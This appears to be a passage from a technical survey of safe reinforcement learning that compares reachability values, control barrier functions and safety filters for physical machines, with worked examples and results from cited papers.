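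*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces the solver with linear functions that bound the nonlinear expressions in the barrier condition from above and below. If the condition holds in the worst case these bounds allow, it holds throughout the region they cover. The method can handle much larger networks than SMT-based tools can. It can check whether a system stays in a set, but the paper leaves certificates for reaching a goal to future work.

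### Choosing between the three

All three functions can mark a safe set, but they need different inputs and differ in what they contain about the task:

| | Reachability value | Control barrier function | Safe value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it encodes | The worst margin on the safest trajectory | A set the system can stay in, and how fast it may approach the edge | The best return without failure, with lower values for doomed states |
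| What it needs | A safety margin, and either a model or experience | A set that a controller can keep the system in, the dynamics and the limits on actions | A reward, a signal of failure and a large enough penalty |
| What it contains about the task | Nothing | Nothing | How to do it as well as safety permits |

A controller that only maximises the reachability value is safe but rarely useful. The car would brake at once and stay where it stopped. Adding a goal fixes this. Hsu and colleagues tested their reach-avoid method on a simulated particle moving through a field of obstacles. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which added up a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for hitting an obstacle. The ordinary method worked reasonably well only with a suitable penalty, and its paths often passed close to obstacles. The reach-avoid controller kept its distance, because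 its value depends on the margin along the way. The comparison somewhat favours the reach-avoid method, which used a discount factor of 0.9999. The ordinary method used 0.95, which gives late penalties less weight.

Reaching a goal is a narrow kind of task, and a reachability value cannot represent preferences such as saving fuel or driving smoothly. A safe value function can include anything that a reward can express, and ordinary algorithms can learn it. But a new reward requires a new safe value function, whereas reachability values, barrier functions, and a kernel recovered from a safe value function all remain valid when the task changes, as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

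## Does a safety filter reduce performance?

A reachability value or a barrier function does not depend on the task, so an engineer can use one to build a safety filter between any controller and the machine. The task controller, which can be a half-trained neural network or a human driver, proposes an action. A monitor checks the action, and the filter substitutes another if it is unsafe.

### Three ways to check an action

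A value-based filter uses the reachability value to check whether a proposed action keeps the system in the safe set. If it does, the filter passes the action through unchanged. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over. For the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, the filter allows any action until the car is 40 m away, where the fallback brakes fully.

A barrier-based filter instead picks the allowed action that is closest to the proposed one:

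$$\min_u\ \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

With the barrier function from the previous section, the car at 60 m from the wall has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the task controller proposes 1 m/s², the filter applies 2.5 m/s² instead, but it leaves a proposal of 3 m/s² unchanged. For many machines, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the action, so finding the safe action closest to the proposed one is a quadratic program that a computer can solve at every control step.

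A rollout-based filter runs a short simulation in which it applies the proposed action for one step and then switches to the fallback controller. It permits the action only if the fallback reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. The engineer doesn't need to know the viability kernel, but the filter will reject any action after which this particular fallback fails. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three fallback-based filters by the states in which each stays inactive.

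### The usual complaints

One complaint is that filters are conservative. Suppose a rollout-based filter for the car uses a fallback that brakes at only 2.5 m/s². At 20 m/s it then steps in 80 m from the wall instead of 40 m. If the car cannot accelerate and earns one unit per metre, discounted by $e^{-t/10}$ as before, the best safe return from 80 m is 65.0, but this filter allows at most 62.3. Delays also make the filter step in earlier, because the car travels another 2 m if the filter's information is 0.1 seconds old. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, lists a filter's requirements, including fresh state estimates and a fallback in case the filter's own optimisation fails.

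Another complaint is chattering. If a robot's goal is behind a wall and its controller always drives straight at the goal, the filter backs the robot away, the controller drives it forward again, and this can repeat indefinitely. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to predict the filter's behaviour when planning the task.

The evidence is mixed on whether filters also slow down learning, as is often believed. They limit what an agent can explore, but the agent wastes less time on crashes.

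### A filter that only blocks unsafe actions

Oh and colleagues prove that a good enough filter does not lower the return that a safe agent can eventually reach. They allow random dynamics but require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. They therefore use the robust kernel, which accounts for every random outcome, and an action is safe if every possible next state is in this kernel.

Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. The filter is perfect, or least restrictive, if it meets two conditions:

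- $\phi(s,a)$ is always a safe action.
- If $a$ is safe, then $\phi(s,a) = a$.

The agent trains with the filter switched on and treats it as part of the environment. Its Bellman equation is

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \Big[\, r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big]$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. As $a$ runs through all actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones. The first condition keeps every unsafe action out, and the second ensures that no safe action is missing. The maximum is therefore the same as a maximum over safe actions only, which gives the Bellman equation of the constrained problem. Both equations have a single solution, so the best filtered return equals the constrained optimum from every state in the kernel.

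This argument holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one. The optimum is the same whether the filter picks the closest safe action or brakes hard.

The theorem also covers controllers that are only nearly optimal. If a controller comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best filtered return, then with the filter it is within $\varepsilon$ of the constrained optimum. The filter keeps any controller safe, however badly it has learned its task. This is an advantage over failure penalties, under which a nearly optimal controller can still be certain to fail eventually.

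The filter has to stay on after training, because the agent gets the same reward for proposing an unsafe action as for proposing its safe replacement, and so isn't taught to prefer the safe one. The filter also has to be on during training. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a dangerous gap or by a long detour. A controller trained without the filter heads for the gap and gets stuck in front of it once the filter is switched on, whereas one trained with the filter learns to take the detour.

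### What the theorem assumes

The main assumption is that the engineer has a perfect filter. This requires knowing the whole kernel, which is the same difficulty that led practitioners to use failure penalties. The kernel must also be non-empty, which rules out systems where unbounded noise can cause a failure from any state. Training has to start inside the kernel, and the rewards have to be bounded. The dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time, which excludes filters that improve during training.

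Existing convergence proofs for algorithms such as Q-learning still apply, because the filtered environment is an ordinary decision process. The proofs' other requirements, including enough exploration, must still hold. The theorem does not cover how long learning takes.

Even a perfect filter does not recover the return lost to the safety constraint. Oh and colleagues write that the perceived trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent", but they compare the filtered agent with the best safe controller. When the robot from the earlier example is at the near edge of its shelf, its return under a perfect filter is still 1.63 lower than it would be without the constraint.

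If a filter is safe but stricter than necessary, the same reasoning shows only that the agent can reach the best return available with the actions the filter allows. For the car with the timid fallback, that return was 62.3 instead of 65.0. So a filter can lower the best safe return only by blocking safe actions, and the loss may be small even if it blocks many of them.

### When some risk is allowed

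Shields are a closely related idea from formal verification, and some allow a small risk of failure. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) explains why learned shields often intervene too much. An earlier method, Recovery RL, judges an action by the risk of failure if the current mixture of task controller and fallback continues. That includes risks the task controller might take later, even though the shield could still prevent them. *RECREG* trains the fallback only to minimise the probability of failure and judges each action as if the fallback took over immediately afterwards, so the shield permits more actions as the fallback improves.

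The task controller provably converges to the best controller that respects a separate risk limit at each step. This can still fall short of the best controller under an overall limit. If the overall limit is split evenly over 1,000 steps, an agent that faces danger at only one step can use only a thousandth of its total allowed risk. A proposed alternative is to track the remaining allowed risk and subtract only the immediate risk of each action.

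Another shield, ProbShield, preserves the optimum under the overall limit, but the agent has to learn in a much more complicated action space. ProbShield has a better optimum than RECREG, but it had lower returns on all four test tasks when both methods knew the exact dynamics, apparently because its optimum is harder to find. For example, its average return on a gridworld with bombs was 19.0, compared with 26.3 for RECREG.

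### A car inside a square wall

Oh and colleagues tested filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed goal without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. They trained soft actor-critic for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five random seeds each.

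The car's observations have at least 40 dimensions, far too many to compute the kernel on a grid, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an approximate reachability value and a fallback controller. The value-based filter uses the learned value. The rollout-based filter simulates the fallback controller for up to 100 steps and permits the proposed action only if the simulated car slows almost to a standstill, a state known to be safe. The researchers hadn't trained the fallback controller to stop, but it had learned to slow down near obstacles or turn on the spot.

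With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in either task in any of the five runs. The value-based filter allowed some violations because the learned value has errors, but fewer than either baseline, constrained policy optimization (CPO) or soft actor-critic without a filter. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and unfiltered soft actor-critic had the most on Circle.

On Goal, both filtered agents and the unfiltered one reached about the same return. CPO was well behind after 100,000 steps but caught up when it trained for longer. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and reached a clearly higher return than all the others. CPO had almost no return after 150,000 steps, and with longer training it only matched the unfiltered agent and the one with the value-based filter.

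An unfiltered agent could in principle copy any filtered one, so its lower return on Circle means it hadn't found its own optimum. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the car from wasting experience on crashes into the wall. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter had less to prevent.

The comparison doesn't count the 2 million steps used beforehand to train the safety controller behind the filters, which is 20 times the number allotted to the Goal task. The same controller can be reused for many tasks, however. The rollout-based filter also needs an accurate simulator while the car is driving. Even the unfiltered agent had an incentive to avoid violations, because a violation ended the episode and with it all future reward. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much the constraint reduces performance compared with an agent that ignores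 it.

### Different proposals, same result

Real filters can interfere with learning even when they permit every safe action. Suppose actions up to 0.5 are safe and the filter picks the closest safe action. Proposals of 0.6 and 1.0 both become 0.5, so they lead to the same next state and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

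Aliasing causes trouble for algorithms that improve a controller by following the slope of a learned value function. The true value is flat above 0.5. If the best safe action is 0.3 and the controller currently proposes 0.8, the slope is zero, so the algorithm has no signal to lower the proposal, and the controller can go on executing 0.5 forever. Aliasing does no harm if the best safe action happens to be 0.5. With several action variables, only the slope perpendicular to the edge of the safe set vanishes, so the controller can still learn to move along the edge.

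This doesn't contradict the theorem. The optimum still exists, but the algorithm may not reach it. When it doesn't, in the theorem's terms, the algorithm no longer explores enough or no longer converges.

### Inside the environment or inside the controller?

Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or build it into the controller as a final layer. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both cases, though the learning process can differ.

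If the filter is part of the environment, the learned value function takes the proposed action as input and has to learn the flat region from data. A neural network's estimate of a flat region is rarely perfectly flat, so it may give a controller that proposes actions outside the safe region some slope to follow. If the filter is part of the controller, the value function takes only executed actions as input, but the algorithm has to differentiate through the filter. In the example, the executed action is $\min(u, 0.5)$, whose derivative is exactly zero above 0.5, so the controller gets no gradient from the value function there.

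The difference disappears for algorithms with random proposals that learn only the value of states, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C). Markgraf and colleagues show that every update in these algorithms is identical wherever the filter is placed.

The remedies all penalise the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. When the filter is part of the environment, engineers usually subtract this distance, times a weight, from the reward. When the filter is part of the controller, they can add it to the quantity that the controller is trained to minimise. This addition moves proposals only to the edge of the safe set, because the distance is zero everywhere inside the set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second value function that predicts all future penalties. It can move proposals into the interior if acting cautiously now avoids interventions later.

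They compared these options on four simulated tasks using TD3, which trains a deterministic controller. The table gives average returns over seven training runs, where higher (less negative) is better. For each remedy, it shows the result with the best of four weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | ...with reward penalty | Filter in controller | ...with distance penalty | ...with second value function |
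|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Balancing a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigating past obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Building the filter into the controller without a remedy gave much worse performance on three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. With a remedy, it was usually the better choice. Of the two remedies for this design, the second value function did better at balancing, where the best action is often safe anyway. The simple distance penalty did better at navigation, where an obstacle always blocks the direct route and the best safe action is usually at the edge of the safe set.

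Choosing the best weight after the runs makes the remedies look better than they are, and the results varied a lot between runs. Differentiating through the filter took about 3 to 12 times as much computation. An unmodified filter in the environment is therefore a sensible place to start.

In principle, the reward penalty can't lower the best achievable return, because an optimal controller can propose the safe action that the filter would have executed and incur no penalty. In practice, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 2 on the pendulum lowered the average return from −13.2 to −45.5. When A2C learned the navigation task, a weight of 1 lowered the average return from −19.5 to −50.2 and raised the average number of interventions from 57 to 100, even though the penalty was meant to discourage them.

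Goodall and Belardinelli's method deals with aliasing more directly. When the shield rejects an action, the agent records a value of zero for it instead of the value of its replacement. Their proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value and the agent has no reason to prefer a rejected action. If every step gave a reward of -1, zero would be the highest value and the agent would learn to prefer rejected actions. Adding a constant to all rewards fixes this in a task that never ends.

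*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also keeps rejected actions out of the value estimates, by considering only safe actions in the next state. But its filter follows a given rule about which actions are allowed in each state, and such a rule isn't guaranteed to account for the point of no return.

### Getting stuck at an obstacle

Barrier-based filters can also trap a system. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show this with a point that can move in any direction in a plane and should reach the origin. Its controller tries to reduce

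$$V(x) = 3x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2$$

A round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 is centred at $(0,3)$, so its top is at $(0, 4.5)$. (Here $V$ is a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its goal, and not a return.)

If the point arrives from above, the controller pushes it down and the barrier condition keeps it out of the obstacle. It would have to move sideways to get around. Near the top, sliding along the edge by a small angle $\delta$ adds about $6.75\,\delta^2$ to the sideways term of $V$ and subtracts only about $3.4\,\delta^2$ from the vertical term. $V$ rises, so the controller steers the point back to the top, where it stays. Even a point that starts at $(4,4)$, well away from the obstacle, never reaches the origin.

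If $V$ weighted both directions equally, sliding sideways would add only $1.1\,\delta^2$ and the point would slip off the top unless it arrived exactly from above. The trap is therefore due to the combination of controller and filter. (The paper's formal stability condition is stricter than it needs to be. It also restricts the direction into the obstacle, where this example doesn't meet it, but the barrier already takes care of that direction.)

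Reis and colleagues remove the trap by rotating $V$ around the origin whenever the point nears the obstacle, so that the controller's push and the barrier never oppose each other exactly. Every trajectory in their simulations then reached the origin. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all such resting points for a much wider class of systems and proposes another modified quadratic program.

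Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, find that adding a filter to a stable controller can make the system circle endlessly or drift away without limit, as well as come to rest in the wrong place. Stable resting points of this kind can occur with many controllers and filter settings, even when the safe set is convex and so has no obstacle in the middle. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, add guarantees that the system still converges when the filter plans ahead with a model, and demonstrate them on a driver assistance system.

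In all this work, engineers design the controller first and then add the filter or barrier condition by a fixed formula. A reinforcement learning agent that trains with the filter on would earn little reward by staying on top of the obstacle, and moving sideways there is safe, so the best filtered controller goes around. The agent still has to discover this, and a small step sideways may look no better than staying put.

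### Optimal by what measure?

The standard barrier-based filter makes the smallest possible correction at each instant. Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, points out that this is short-sighted and concludes that doubling the correction is enough to make the filter optimal over the whole future.

His simplest example is a point on a line with $\dot x = u$, which must stay at or below $x=0$. Let $u_0$ be the proposed velocity. The standard filter limits the velocity towards the edge to the remaining distance:

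$$u = \min(u_0,\, -x)$$

Suppose the point starts 3 metres from the edge and its controller always proposes 3 metres per second towards it. A perfect filter does nothing until the point reaches the edge. The three filters compare as follows:

| Filter | Distance after 1 second | Distance in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 m | 0 m |
| Standard barrier, $\alpha(h)=h$ | 1.10 m | approaches 0 m |
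| Doubled correction | 1.70 m | 1.5 m |

The doubled filter minimises a cost that builds up over time, less a reward for the final distance from the edge. In this example, when the point is $d$ metres from the edge (with $d$ below 3) and moves towards it at speed $u$, the cost per second is

$$\frac{(3-u)^2}{4\,(3-d)} - d$$

The first term penalizes overriding the controller, and the second rewards distance from the edge. The two terms cancel when the point rests at 1.5 metres. The standard filter ends up with a penalty of 0.75 per second forever, so by this measure it is infinitely worse.

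This is "inverse" optimality because Krstic starts from the filter and constructs a cost that the filter minimises. That cost doesn't include the task's reward, and he acknowledges that the doubled filter is more conservative than the standard one. If the controller proposes 3 metres per second because the reward lies at the edge, the doubled filter keeps the point 1.5 metres from the edge. That is a good choice only if distance from the edge is valuable in itself, for instance because the engineer doesn't quite trust the model.

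## Can a neural network learn a value function that is safe and optimal?

Most of the exact results assume a separate, correct value for every state, as in a table. Systems with more than a few state variables have too many states for this, so practitioners train a neural network to estimate the values. Massiani and colleagues write that their analysis does not hold in this case. They leave open whether a finite failure penalty still makes the best controller safe, and the question appears to remain unsettled. Several methods from 2026 nevertheless come close to zero violations in simulation, and one guarantees safety by checking the network's actions against a model of the system.

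### Shared parameters

Lowering a doomed state's value in a table leaves the entries for nearby states unchanged, but doing so in a network also affects other states because they share parameters. As an extreme case, suppose that a network always gives the same estimate to a safe state worth 10 and a doomed state next to it, and that 5% of the training data for the pair come from the doomed state. Training then sets the estimate to the weighted average of the two values, which is 4.5 if the doomed state is worth −100 and −40.5 if a larger penalty lowers its value to −1,000. An agent that can get a return of 2 elsewhere enters both states in the first case and avoids both in the second, and no penalty makes it enter only the safe one. With a table, the estimate for the safe state would be 10 under either penalty.

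Real networks separate neighbouring states better than this, but they have the most trouble at the edge of the viability kernel, where a safe value function can jump. A continuous network can only approximate a jump with a steep slope, and its estimates are wrong along that slope. A larger penalty increases both the jump and the errors.

Controllers share parameters across states too. For example, a truck controller might have a single adjustable braking distance. Braking late earns 1 more unit of reward per trip, but makes a heavily loaded truck crash. If one trip in 1,000 has a heavy load, the crash penalty must exceed about 1,000 for early braking to be better. If one trip in a million does, it must exceed a million. A controller with a separate entry for every state would brake early only when the truck is heavily loaded, so the penalty it needs would not depend on how often heavy loads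 occur.

The training data also introduce errors. The CartPole agents had poor value estimates in the dangerous states that they rarely visited. Liu and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which an agent that spends most of its training outside the permitted region, or near its edge, may have unreliable reward estimates inside it. The agent then has little guidance on how to do the task well while staying safe.

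### Finding the edge by experience

If the kernel is unknown, the agent has to learn its boundary, which may require some failures. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, asked how much of this boundary an agent needs to know. They start from a given controller and replace each unsafe action with the closest safe one, as many safety filters do.

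Suppose that in some state the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more to stay in the kernel, and its controller proposes 2. The closest safe action is 3, which is 1 away from the proposal. An agent that wrongly believes 2.5 is safe will choose it and leave the kernel. But an agent that wrongly believes only 0.5 is safe will still choose 3, because 3 is closer to the proposal. A mistake is dangerous only if it is about a fatal action at least as close to the proposal as the closest safe action is. The paper calls the set of all such actions, across all viable states, the critical set. In this state, it contains the braking levels from 1 up to but not including 3. If the controller had proposed 4, the critical set would contain no actions in this state, because 4 is safe.

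Their theorem covers any closed set of allowed actions that includes the closest safe ones. Such a set produces the same controller as the true safe set if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. It can therefore contain many fatal actions and still produce the same controller. The agent also needs no special exploration strategy. If it always takes the allowed action closest to the proposal, it keeps trying critical actions until it has ruled them out.

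They tested this on a toy system with one state variable and one control, starting from a cautious guess at the safe actions. Over 20 short episodes, the agent collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. Its final estimate of the safe set was 43% too small, yet its actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2% of the action range, and by at most 10%. With a controller that proposed actions at random, every fatal action in a viable state was critical, so the agent had to learn nearly the whole safe set. After 197 samples, its estimate was 9% too small.

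The theorem holds for a fixed controller, but a reinforcement learning agent keeps changing its controller, which moves the critical set. Massiani and colleagues leave open how this affects the number of samples. The agent also rules out critical actions by trying them, so a robot that learns this way has to survive its failures.

An agent needs some prior knowledge to avoid failures during learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that the problem is otherwise ill-posed, because even the first controller cannot be certified as safe. Its method starts from a rough model with a known error bound and assumes that some controller stays within the cost budget, by some margin, under every system the model allows. It then samples many possible versions of the dynamics and accepts a new controller only if it meets a tightened budget in all of them. As data accumulate, the versions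 become more alike and the method can accept controllers with higher returns.

The proof needs at least one of these versions to be close to the true dynamics. With $n$ state variables, an error limit of $B$, and a number $\phi$ that grows with the closeness required, the number of versions that ensures this with probability $1-\delta$ is

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}$$

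If $B$ is 2, $\phi$ is 1 and the required probability is 99%, two state variables need about 1,900 versions and four need about 750,000. In practice, far fewer were enough. With high probability, every controller used during training meets the budget, and the method finds a nearly optimal one after finitely many episodes. But the budget limits only the expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed it.

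### A return capped by safety

Rao and colleagues propose a way to learn safety and task performance together, without knowing the safe set beforehand. Their agent trains two value functions, also known as critics. The safety critic $Y(s,a)$ estimates the worst safety margin ahead if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its current controller. It satisfies the discounted safety equation described earlier, but with the controller's own next action in place of the safest one. The joint critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return, with the safety critic as a cap. Leaving out disturbances, its equation is

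$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\ K g(s)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{ r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],\ K\,Y(s,a)\Big\}$$

where $r$ is the reward, which is never negative, $g$ the safety margin, and $K$ a constant that puts margins on the same scale as returns. The controller takes the action with the highest $Q$. If both minimums select their first term, the equation reduces to the ordinary $Q = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\max Q]$.

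Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $K$ is 100. A safe action earns 1 per step forever and keeps a margin of 0.5. The cap is 50, well above the return of 10, so $Q$ is 10. A second action also earns 1 now but leads to failure, and its safety value is −0.2. Its cap is −20, so the safety critic acts as a failure penalty, holding $Q$ to at most $0.1 - 18 = -17.9$ however much reward the agent could collect before failing.

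With $K=10$, the safe action's cap drops to 5, and its value drops from 10 to 4.6. Another safe action that earns only 0.6 per step but keeps a margin of 2 is worth 6, so the agent prefers it. A $K$ that is too small therefore makes the agent give up reward for distance from danger, even when the agent still avoids every fatal action. In an exact table, by contrast, a failure penalty above the threshold never changes the values of safe states.

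Learning both critics at once can be unstable. Each equation is a contraction while the other critic stays fixed, so it would then converge to a single solution. But a tiny change in $Q$ can switch the preferred action, which changes the controller and therefore the safety values that cap $Q$. The remedy is to train the safety critic much faster, so that its values are nearly correct for the current controller before $Q$ changes again. In the proof, the ratio of the joint critic's learning rate to the safety critic's shrinks to zero. In the experiments, the joint critic learned at half the rate of the safety critic.

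For problems with finitely many states, actions and disturbances, Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges to the constrained optimum if $K$ is large enough. The resulting controller keeps the system in the robust kernel under every disturbance. The result is local because it assumes that learning first brings $Q$ close to a function that gives safe actions nonnegative values and fatal ones clearly negative values. From there, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially. The proof also assumes that the safety critic is negative for fatal actions, which discounting can prevent, as it did for the cart that looked safe four metres from a drop. The guarantee covers only the learned controller, so the agent may still fail while it trains.

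### How large does the scale have to be?

The cap must never interfere with a safe action, so $K$ times the smallest relevant safety value must be at least as large as the highest possible return. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$, and $\delta$ is the lowest safety value of any safe controller in any viable state, a sufficient scale is

$$K^* = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

For $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, $K$ must be at least 1,010, because a cap of $0.1K$ has to reach 101, the highest immediate reward plus the highest possible later return.

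$\delta$ is the smallest margin of any viable state, because a controller that stays in the kernel never reaches a state with a smaller margin, and one that starts in the worst state can't do better than the margin there. For the car in front of the wall, every position where it can stand still is viable, however close to the wall. On a grid with 10 cm spacing, the smallest positive margin is 0.1 m and $K^*$ is 1,010. Halving the spacing doubles $K^*$. With continuous positions, $\delta$ is zero and no finite $K$ gives this guarantee.

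For that case, Rao and colleagues bound the loss at a finite $K$ by the cost of always keeping a margin of at least

$$\zeta_K = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,K}$$

With $K = 1{,}000$ and the other numbers as before, this margin is about 0.1, so the car would lose at most what it costs to stay 10 cm from the wall. (As stated, the theorem can't apply when $\delta$ is zero, because it requires a controller that keeps this margin from every viable state, including states that are already closer to failure. The argument still works for any starting state from which some controller can keep the margin.)

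A small exact test shows how much the scale matters. A point on a line has to stay between −1 and 1, but its reward is highest at 1.2, so the best safe controller has to brake near the edge. The researchers computed all values on a grid of 60,379 states without neural networks. They compared the joint method with approaches that first compute the task value without any constraint and then remove unsafe actions using an exact safety critic. No method had any violations. The table gives the return lost relative to the constrained optimum:

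| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best task value among safe actions | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Least restrictive safety filter | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Joint method, $K=1{,}000$ | 5.61 | 11.20 |
| Joint method, $K=5{,}000$ | 1.11 | 3.56 |
| Joint method, $K=10{,}000$ | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint method, $K=20{,}000$ | 0 | 0 |

The joint method finds the optimum at the largest scale, but at scales of 10,000 or less it does worse on average than removing unsafe actions from an ordinary task value. This simpler approach loses a little because its task value is calculated as if the agent could leave the safe region later. The loss would be zero if both the choice of action and the value calculation used only safe actions, as they do when an agent trains with a perfect filter.

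### Tests against an adversary

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks in an algorithm called JointSAC, which builds on soft actor-critic. They tested it on 11 simulated tasks. In three, a robot has to keep its balance, and in the other eight, walking robots earn reward for speed but must stay below a speed limit. A second network, the adversary, took the controller's actions as input and pushed on the robot's torso to make it fall or break the limit. They trained each method five times and ran 300 test episodes per training run.

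The table gives average returns for five of the tasks, with the average number of violations per episode in brackets. PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian are standard algorithms with a learned penalty for violations.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
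| Ant, speed limit | 941 (0.00) | 674 (0.05) | 113 (0.89) | 1,252 (0.12) |
| Cheetah, speed limit | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (153) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| Walker, speed limit | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 1,583 (1.56) | 462 (0.76) |

JointSAC's highest average was 0.03 violations per episode, on the hopper task. A fall ends the episode in that task, so about three episodes in a hundred ended in a fall. The spread between runs suggests that nearly all of these falls came from a single training run. PPO-Lagrangian's 153 violations on the cheetah task also seem to come from one bad run out of five.

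On four of the 11 tasks, a Lagrangian method achieved a higher return than JointSAC but had more violations. PPO-Lagrangian's walker, for example, fell in about a quarter of its episodes. Whether its higher return justifies the falls depends on whether the designer puts safety first or weighs it against return.

These results are strong for a method that learns both aims from scratch, but they are evidence only that failures are rare. Even 1,500 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of one in 500. The safety filter was a weaker baseline than it could have been, because it corrected a task controller trained without regard for safety. Oh and colleagues' results suggest that an agent trained with the filter on would have done better. The Lagrangian methods were also at a disadvantage because their cost limit was zero. No controller can have a cost strictly below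 zero, so the usual conditions for strong duality fail, and the learned Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall.

The theory and the experiments differ most in the choice of $K$. The researchers used values from 200 to 1,200, choosing for each task the largest that caused neither violations nor unstable training. On the inverted pendulum, the agent earns 1 per step, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the chosen $K$ of 200 meets the theorem's condition only if every viable state has a margin of at least 0.5. A larger $K$ generally raised the return, but too large a value made training unstable on the walker task. Failure penalties present the same dilemma, since a large penalty is better in theory but networks learn better with a small one.

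Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee does not hold under neural approximation and that $K$ needs tuning. They also note that the method assumes a continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the state, both of which a robot in a cluttered house may lack.

### A price for every state

Lagrangian methods usually learn one multiplier, a weight on constraint violations, and apply it in every state. If safety must hold from every starting state, each state has its own constraint and needs its own multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, use a second network that takes a state and outputs its multiplier. They argue that a single multiplier tends to make a controller too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in dangerous ones.

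Earlier networks that output a Lagrange multiplier for each state oscillated badly, partly because the states share parameters. Suppose the multiplier is $\lambda(x) = wx$, with one parameter $w$. If there is a violation at $x=1$, the usual update raises $w$, and the multiplier at $x=3$ rises three times as much as the one at $x=1$, even if $x=3$ is safe. Real networks do this less crudely, but they still give safe states near a hazard multipliers that are too high. A hazard's multiplier can also become too low. When the controller improves and stops visiting the hazard, the network trains on other states, and its multiplier for the hazard can drift back down.

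Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They first compute the price that each sampled state ought to have, and then train the network to match these targets. If $F(x)$ measures how unsafe the current controller is from state $x$, with positive values for violations, the target is

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}(x) = \max\{\lambda(x) + \rho F(x),\ 0\}$$

where $\rho$ is a step size. With $\rho=10$ and a current price of 2, a state with $F = 0.3$ gets a target of 5, and a state with $F = -0.1$ gets a target of 1. In the one-parameter example, the safe state at $x=3$ would now hold $w$ down, because it has a target of its own.

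They also add a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect as soon as a violation occurs, while the learned multiplier is still adjusting. They prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions and that any controller the method then settles on is safe and optimal. In their experiments, the method had better returns and fewer violations than earlier algorithms, and the learned multipliers reliably indicated which states were risky.

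### Updates that serve both aims

Hao and colleagues, whose braking results appeared at the start, avoid penalties and instead adjust the direction of each update. Their risk function gives each state a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, this number is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, or zero if there is never a violation. As with other discounted safety values, a crash far in the future gives a number that a network can easily fail to distinguish from zero.

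At each update, one direction in parameter space raises the return fastest and another lowers the risk fastest. If they are more than 90 degrees apart, a small step along either one worsens the other objective. The method then removes from each direction the part that opposes the other and takes a weighted sum of what is left. For example, if the two directions are 120 degrees apart, the result points halfway between them, 60 degrees from each, so a small enough step both raises the return and lowers the risk.

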